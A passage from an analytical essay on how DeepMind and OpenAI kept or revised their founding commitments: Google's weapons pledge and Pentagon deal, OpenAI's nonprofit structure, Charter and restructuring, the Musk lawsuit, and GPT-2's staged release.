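Turner thinks this is backwards because an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency, a large financial stake in the company and friends among its leaders. He also points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Pichai had turned down the alternative. The timing makes it look like a rationalization, but Hassabis may have learned from the failed negotiations, and the one board DeepMind had tried gave him little reason to trust boards. The two men agree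 that a board can fail, but they disagree about whether a well-placed insider is more reliable. That depends on what the insider does when a decision would hurt the company.

DeepMind's remaining separation from Google shrank in April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Around that time, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." In his message announcing the merger, he recalled that when he and Legg started DeepMind in 2010, many people thought of general AI as science fiction. The founders had once used the prospect of AGI to argue for distance from Google, and Hassabis now used it to argue for joining Google's other researchers, though the mission can't have required both. Hassabis lost independence in the merger but gained authority over most of Google's AI research.

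### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (quoted in Intelligibberish, *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work*, 2026).

Hassabis gave fuller reasons in an interview with Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that powerful language models were now widely available, so Google's refusal to supply them would achieve less than it once had. He also thought that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was unusually capable, for example in defending against AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He said Google would go ahead with military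 work only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and he was comfortable that it had the right people and committees to judge this.

Hassabis told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed." This is close to what Anteby and Molnár found at Snecma, where writers mentioned an awkward fact but surrounded it with things readers valued. In another interview, Hassabis went further and said nothing had changed about Google's principles. Turner objects that a company changes its principles when it removes prohibitions from them. The claim about values is easier to defend, because a person can keep the same values and decide that a rule no longer serves them. But staff and outsiders can't check a company's intent the way they can check whether it has kept a rule.

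At a staff meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said Google DeepMind was "leaning more" into defense and national security work, according to Claw Times, which relied on a Business Insider report about a recording. He said it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments" (CreatiAI, 2026).

Three months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a spokesperson described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. OpenAI and Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, while Anthropic had refused.

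The agreement says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts said this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI says it has kept full discretion over its own safety settings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google's terms let the government do anything lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, which makes the two hard to compare.

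Google said it was proud to be among the companies supporting national security, in a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google also repeated its view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Defenders of the agreement can also argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how a country defends itself.

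Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that democracies need military AI, but argues that Google could still have offered it for uses such as missile defense under a contract that ruled out targeting without human control. He had drafted 25 pages of such terms and sent them to Hassabis, who referred him to senior policy staff, but they never gave him an assessment.

The agreement also makes it hard to apply Hassabis's own test of weighing a use's benefits against its risks, because the Pentagon is unlikely to tell Google what it does with Gemini on classified networks. Google can still review projects whose purpose it knows in advance, and Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But Google has given up its most important means of control over how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

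### Staff who quote the promises back

In May 2024, before the pledge disappeared, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google, the lab's owner, to drop its military contracts, TIME reported that August. They argued that military work conflicted with both DeepMind's mission statement and Google's AI principles.

The protests grew in 2026. Turner gathered about 250 signatures, mostly from the lab, on a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose an unrestricted deal. Just before the Pentagon agreement, about 600 Google employees signed an open letter to Pichai. "We want to see AI benefit humanity," they wrote, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The lab's mission statement also ends with the words "benefit humanity." In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a DeepMind researcher said managers had repeatedly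 told staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon.

In May a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, traces the campaign to the removal in February 2025 of the weapons pledge, which Google had made to all its employees in 2018. Turner's argument also cites the terms of the 2014 sale. That part may reach fewer people, since most of the lab's current staff joined long after the sale and may know of its terms only from the press.

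Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October. She told Biddle, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), that she had thought of DeepMind as "a dream company". In her farewell letter, she called the idea of AI that decarbonizes power grids and benefits humanity a "fantasy world". Turner accused the company of abandoning its story, while Liguori no longer believed it. The BBC found other staff who had resigned or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

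People who resign in protest get more attention than people who stay, so resignation statements are a poor guide to what most of the lab thinks. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees had not heard of the open letter or the deal. The same researcher said that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good." The mission had been a reason for at least some of them to work there.

The protests did not change the agreement. Google had let the Maven contract lapse in 2018 after employees objected, but layoffs have since weakened tech workers' leverage, and Google has restricted internal discussion. The Maven episode had more effect outside the company. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in early 2026 because it had walked away before, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

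### Whether the science has lasted better

In August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power away from London and reduced the lab's independence. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

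Hassabis's new role favors the scientific part of the mission. According to Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive and had recently been most animated when talking about Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. DeepMind's scientific results are also easy to verify, and biologists around the world use AlphaFold's predictions.

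But much of the lab's work has moved towards products. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans left for Anthropic in 2026, and one engineer told Nolan that coding was now a big focus inside the lab. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun holding back some research papers to protect its competitive position. The lab still does important science, but scientific projects now compete with Gemini for people and attention.

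The governance promises have fared much worse. The ethics board stopped meeting, the independence talks failed, and Google withdrew its weapons pledge and then gave the Pentagon broad access to Gemini. Only the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons formally remains. Its signers either disagree with critics such as Turner about how it fits with the Pentagon agreement or have not publicly said how it does.

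One likely reason for the difference is that Google gains from the science. A Nobel Prize attracts researchers and customers, and AlphaFold never required Google to turn down a large client. A limit on military use costs Google no revenue until the military wants to buy, and Google faced much more pressure to sell in 2026 than in 2014. Hassabis now wants a check on AI labs from outside the company. In 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the most advanced labs, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. The same post mentions the condition he attached to the 2014 sale and calls what became of it "a cautionary tale".

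## OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit

Fear of Google was one of the main reasons for starting OpenAI, but its launch announcement did not mention Google. On December 11, 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It promised to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman, Musk, Amazon Web Services and other backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

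The founders' emails show this rivalry, and many of them became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought against OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff earned startup-like pay. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

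Musk also supplied the $1 billion figure. He wrote that OpenAI needed a much bigger number than $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. The nonprofit raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024).

The founders wrote in the announcement that "the goal and the structure are right". Three weeks earlier, however, Musk had privately told Altman that the planned structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

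The text of OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website, the founders say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy that the Future of Life Institute posted on launch day, ends the sentence with "as is possible safely". It is unclear from the copies who changed the sentence, when, or why. The word "safely" would have helped OpenAI later, when it had to explain why it was withholding research.

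### How the meaning of "open" changed

Many people took the company's name literally. At launch, Higginbotham (2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. The founders had promised slightly less. They said they would encourage researchers to publish, which still allowed the lab to keep some work private. But OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017 said that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

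In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that openness could be dangerous and sent him a blog post. It argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup" to his reply.

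That March, a fact checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply saying that giving research away was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. Musk approved this answer too.

The founders therefore held the second meaning early on, rather than inventing it years later to excuse secrecy, and they made some of it public. On an "About" page from around 2017, OpenAI said that it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for withholding technology over safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future. It dropped the sentence about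 open sharing from its tax filing for that year.

After Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The email is good evidence of that, but in the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. Those words suggest that the founders expected their openness to attract researchers but did not plan to remain as open. In the same post, OpenAI cited the free version of ChatGPT as an example of the broad access it had promised.

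OpenAI's early statements gave safety as the only reason for secrecy. Once OpenAI began selling access to its models, it also had a commercial reason not to help competitors. Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that after the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only to paying customers and kept its inner workings secret. An outsider usually can't tell whether a lab is withholding a method because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

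By 2025, Altman was describing the early years as the less open period. In a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025), he recalled that many people around the company had thought AI should be "in the hands of a few trusted people". He contrasted this with a new path of "democratic AI", in which everyone could use tools such as ChatGPT. His account of the early years is partly true, since in June 2015 he proposed that he, Musk and three others decide how to use the technology whenever the right course was not obvious. But in the same email he called for AI that empowered individuals, and the founders publicly promised to distribute it broadly. Altman's later version leaves out that promise, which makes selling a mass-market product look like a move towards openness.

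### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's most unusual commitment, made in its 2018 Charter, was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

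This assist clause goes well beyond a general claim to care about safety, because it describes a sacrifice and roughly when OpenAI would have to make it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to building AGI. OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge" of AI to influence how AGI affects society. A manager could cite the Charter to justify racing ahead or, in other circumstances, stopping.

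OpenAI kept using the clause as evidence of its good intentions. In 2019 it said it would merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors got nothing. In a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, it cited the clause as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

The clause is missing from the five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker promise, because a company can collaborate with rivals and still compete with them. Altman also promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles, but did not explain why the clause was missing.

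The Charter's clause committing OpenAI to step aside remains formally in place. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Delaware's attorney general had made its use a condition of the company's restructuring the year before. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI has stopped featuring the clause when it explains itself, and that same June it named the five new principles as the ones guiding its work (OpenAI, 2026).

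### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

By 2017, the founders had concluded that progress towards AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, required more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained the change under the heading "The mission comes first", and said it might revise the structure again as the world changed. OpenAI had presented its goal and its structure together as right in 2015, but now it described the structure as something it could adjust to serve the goal.

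At the time, OpenAI also said it would focus exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products. Four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became its preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict the founding philosophy. He said licensing would pay for AGI, and OpenAI would refuse any license that went against the mission.

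In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It divided its history into periods, much as Suddaby and colleagues say companies do when they want to justify change. By its account, it began as a lab, for which a nonprofit "seemed fitting", also became a startup in 2019, and now had to become "an enduring company". A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas like health care and education. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that this would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

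Five months later, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman opened his letter to staff with "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." He presented the nonprofit's control as continuous with the founding, although OpenAI had earlier used its history to argue for ending that control.

In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct by then, because OpenAI had abandoned its December plan to do so. But the lawyers were answering a petition from April, when that plan still stood.

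OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The table follows the comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can stop unsafe releases |
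| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

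When the restructuring closed, however, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 may be an exception, but it failed.

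Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models, which its earlier rights had excluded. That exclusion had been one of the clearest links between the nonprofit and its original purpose, because it left the nonprofit free to decide not to sell AGI at all.

OpenAI's reasons for the profit cap changed as well. In the 2023 essay, it said the cap reduced the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. In 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. His argument doesn't answer the safety concern. Competition may well keep any one company from capturing most of the profits, but it also gives each company more reason to release models quickly.

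### The word "safely" in the tax filings

American nonprofits describe their mission in their annual tax returns, and the IRS can use it to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison compared OpenAI's wording for each year from 2016 to 2024. At first, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In the 2021 filing, it planned to develop and deploy that technology itself. In the 2022 filing, it added that its AI would benefit humanity "safely". In the 2024 filing, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

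The shorter version does not mention safety. It also drops the claim that OpenAI is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had stayed in the filings for years after OpenAI took on investors. Earlier filings all mentioned safe AI in some form, but only those for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reported that the word had appeared in all of them.

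Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, wrote that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. He also argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The deletion is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the remaining sentence comes from the 2018 Charter and OpenAI had used it publicly for years. In the Charter, though, OpenAI followed that sentence with a promise to try to build safe AGI. Delaware's conditions partly address Ebrahim's concern about accountability, because they give directors a specific duty on safety, which the deleted word in the tax return never did.

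OpenAI now dates the Charter's wording to its founding. Its lawyers wrote that the founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI was still dedicated to "that same mission". Delaware's attorney general repeated this account. But the founders did not use the term AGI in their launch announcement, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2024 that it had rephrased the mission. This revision is smaller than the one in the histories of Cadbury, because both of OpenAI's versions promise to benefit humanity. But the newer wording commits OpenAI to a particular technology, which suits a company raising billions to build it.

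### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The central dispute was over what the founders had promised and who had broken the promise, though witnesses also discussed Altman's removal in November 2023.

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. Musk said that Altman "stole a charity". His lawyers argued that after 2019 the others had moved staff and intellectual property into the business and left the nonprofit a "shell". They said that OpenAI abandoned open sourcing and safety and enriched insiders after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated $38 million without conditions. They said he had supported a for-profit company, left when he couldn't control it, and sued to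 hurt a competitor.

Notes from a September 2017 call undermine Musk's version. In a court filing, his lawyers had quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a longer passage, in which Musk asks how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp", meaning a public benefit or ordinary corporation. He wanted the nonprofit to survive only "in some form" and said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", so he was already thinking about how to explain the change. According to an OpenAI timeline, he registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose that month. The talks collapsed because he wanted majority ownership and control, which the others refused.

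Brockman's private journal is more awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they created a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. In another entry, reported by Tom's Hardware, he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

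OpenAI says that Musk demanded a commitment to the nonprofit, and that Brockman and Sutskever refused because they did not want to deceive him. It says they never told him they had accepted, and that his staff knew what they preferred. The surrounding notes fit this account. By the time OpenAI created its for-profit in 2019, Musk had left and, according to OpenAI, had encouraged the others to raise billions. The journal therefore doesn't prove that Brockman lied, but it does show that one founder saw a moral problem in changing the structure, a change OpenAI tends to present as a practical matter.

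At the trial, Brockman said he had supported the original promise to work for humanity without any pressure to make money. He also conceded that his stake in OpenAI's business could be worth over $20 billion, possibly nearly $30 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. The people who decided the mission required a for-profit company therefore gained enormously from that decision. The size of Brockman's stake doesn't show why he supported the change, however, since OpenAI argues that it needed to offer equity to recruit and keep good researchers.

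On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than the three-year limit. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

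Outside the court, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the finding was about a deadline and can't confirm that. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, but Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to be decided on a narrow legal question about timing, which would again leave the dispute over the mission unresolved.

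Musk had meanwhile started a rival, xAI, in March 2023. Like OpenAI in its founding story, xAI set out to challenge whoever led in AI. When Musk left OpenAI, he said that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself, and by 2023 OpenAI had become a leader too. But xAI began as a for-profit public benefit corporation rather than a nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyers stress that it has no charitable mission. In 2016 Musk had written that no single company or person should control AI and that this was why "we created OpenAI", but a year later he was asking for control of OpenAI.

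### Whether the structure was only a means

OpenAI generally answers its critics by saying that benefiting humanity was always the goal and the legal structure was only a means to it. The early emails partly support this. Altman first suggested a nonprofit as one possible arrangement, and Musk had doubts about it before the launch. Both sides later agreed that donations would not be enough, so OpenAI did not make up the need for money afterwards. In December 2018, months after leaving, Musk told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

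In 2015, OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave people a reason to believe its promise to benefit humanity. The founders wrote that freedom from financial obligations would let them focus better on a positive human impact. Outsiders could check that OpenAI had no shareholders, but not whether its founders had good intentions. The founders also hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to "the best in the field", and Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Researchers who turned down better-paid jobs because OpenAI was a nonprofit had reason to see the structure as part of what they were offered.

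OpenAI's need for capital also doesn't show that every change it planned was necessary. According to Gioino, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured. That December, OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control under the title "Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission". The attorneys general objected, and OpenAI restructured with the nonprofit still formally in control and Microsoft still an investor, so at least the plan to end that control had not been necessary for the mission.

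## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's founders had agreed by 2016 that the lab might one day keep dangerous research to itself. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote more convincing prose than its predecessors, and published a much smaller version. It released the full model nine months later. One of the people who handled the release considers it an early success for careful publication, while OpenAI has since described it as a kind of caution that it no longer needs.

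### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening sentence, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects that appeared often in that text, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

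The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew others could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise to publish a larger model.

In May, OpenAI said it would stage the release, publishing a family of models gradually, from weaker to stronger, so that people could study each one before the next appeared. Selected researchers would get the larger versions early. The table uses OpenAI's later, slightly higher counts of each model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

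| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could help people deceive and abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | People find GPT-2's text convincing, and detecting it is hard |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August model, with no strong evidence of misuse |

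Much of the evidence came from partners at four universities and research institutes. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

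Attempts to detect generated text were also discouraging. OpenAI thought a usable detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the best methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The difference matters because most text online is genuine. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million genuine posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

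By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector still caught only about 95% of the full model's output. But a new Cornell survey made OpenAI more willing to publish. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model, so releasing it seemed to add little to what anyone could already do. A staged release is meant to work this way, but comparing each model only with the previous one can make a large overall change look small. The May model had scored 6.07, so the full model's gain over it was more than four times its gain over the August model.

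OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By then other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give future developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release" in any of its four announcements about GPT-2 in 2019, though people often remember the company declaring this. Journalists used the phrase almost at once. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) quotes a headline from the first days about a text generator "so good, it's considered too dangerous to release", and another early headline was TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. Neither headline specified who had made this judgment. By November, The Verge attributed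 it to OpenAI in the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

The headlines had some basis, since OpenAI withheld the model over fears of misuse and so evidently saw some danger in releasing it. But they left out OpenAI's doubts about its own decision and presented GPT-2 itself as the threat. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they were more worried about AI text generators in general. If OpenAI had called GPT-2 uniquely dangerous, the lack of known misuse would count heavily against that claim. A warning that text generators were becoming dangerous could still be right even if nobody ever misused GPT-2.

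### Hype, openness and easy copying

Critics complained first about publicity. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists under an embargo, so their articles all appeared on the same day. The language researcher Matt Gardner wrote that he knew of no researchers who had seen the large model, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" inflated the story. According to The Next Web, Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, responded to the uproar by saying that the company wanted a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should assess them.

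The embargo shows that OpenAI wanted press coverage, which it would have needed both to start a public debate and to promote itself. It also hoped to recruit, and ended its February and November announcements by inviting readers to apply for jobs. None of this shows that the company exaggerated its fears. But because OpenAI gave reporters access before independent researchers, its claims were harder to check while they were in the news.

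A second complaint was that secrecy harmed research, because scientists could not reproduce the results without the code and training details. Others said that withholding the model was pointless because it was easy to copy. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modeling replicated GPT-2 that August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These complaints conflict, but both could be partly true. Copying GPT-2 took skill and computing power, so the policy may have hindered ordinary academics while barely slowing a well-funded propagandist.

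Some who favored release were cautious. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, presents the case for publishing because few people had yet done so carefully. The post leaves open whether OpenAI should have released the model and says the question needs people from several fields.

The policy also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejects the comparison with Photoshop, which had long let people fake images without causing disaster, because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It argues that AI research can keep progressing only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they publish.

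OpenAI's best answer to the charge of futility is that other labs also held back. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a model that size. Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models, explicitly adopted a similar staged approach, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released only a version of its text generator comparable to the GPT-2 models already public. These groups may have had their own reasons, and the restraint ended that autumn when others published larger models. But for about six months, OpenAI's example seems to have influenced competitors.

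### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

In March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new explanation for OpenAI's caution, with the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2 as the example. According to the document, OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump, when systems that solved toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. On that view, developers can practice for the jump only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

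OpenAI now expected progress to be steady, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe. It used this view to justify iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive systems and learning about safety from their use. The passage about GPT-2 was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

Miles Brundage, who had since left the company, wrote the February 2019 announcement with six others and was listed first on the May update. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the new post but objected to its account of GPT-2. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He added that "none of it" depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI did not respond to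 Nolan's request for comment.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI did not mention AGI or a sudden jump in any of its four announcements. It worried that people could use GPT-2 or a slightly better model to produce fake news and spam. In August it predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time, which suggests that it expected gradual change. Even in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had withheld GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications" and did not explain how these concerns followed from expecting a jump.

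OpenAI's account is better supported on another point, that the company was practicing. In February 2019 it quoted its Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance. It hoped the decision would serve as a case study. OpenAI also finished its release schedule after others had released larger models, which was more caution than GPT-2 alone required. But practicing also makes sense when progress is gradual, because a lab that expects each model to be riskier than the last has reason to try out its procedures early. Some staff may have privately expected a jump, so public documents can't confirm "none of it".

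Brundage also goes a little too far in calling the release fully consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI withheld the model in February and did not announce a plan to release it in stages until May. OpenAI's later account focuses on the February decision, while Brundage describes what the company did from May to November.

In a staged release, the developer holds back a stronger model it has already built while people study weaker ones. Under iterative deployment, it can release its best system as soon as that system passes its tests, and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI had a particular reason to hold GPT-2 back, because it was going to publish the model's weights, the file that lets anyone run it, and could never recall them. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can change it or switch it off.

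### Who has to prove what

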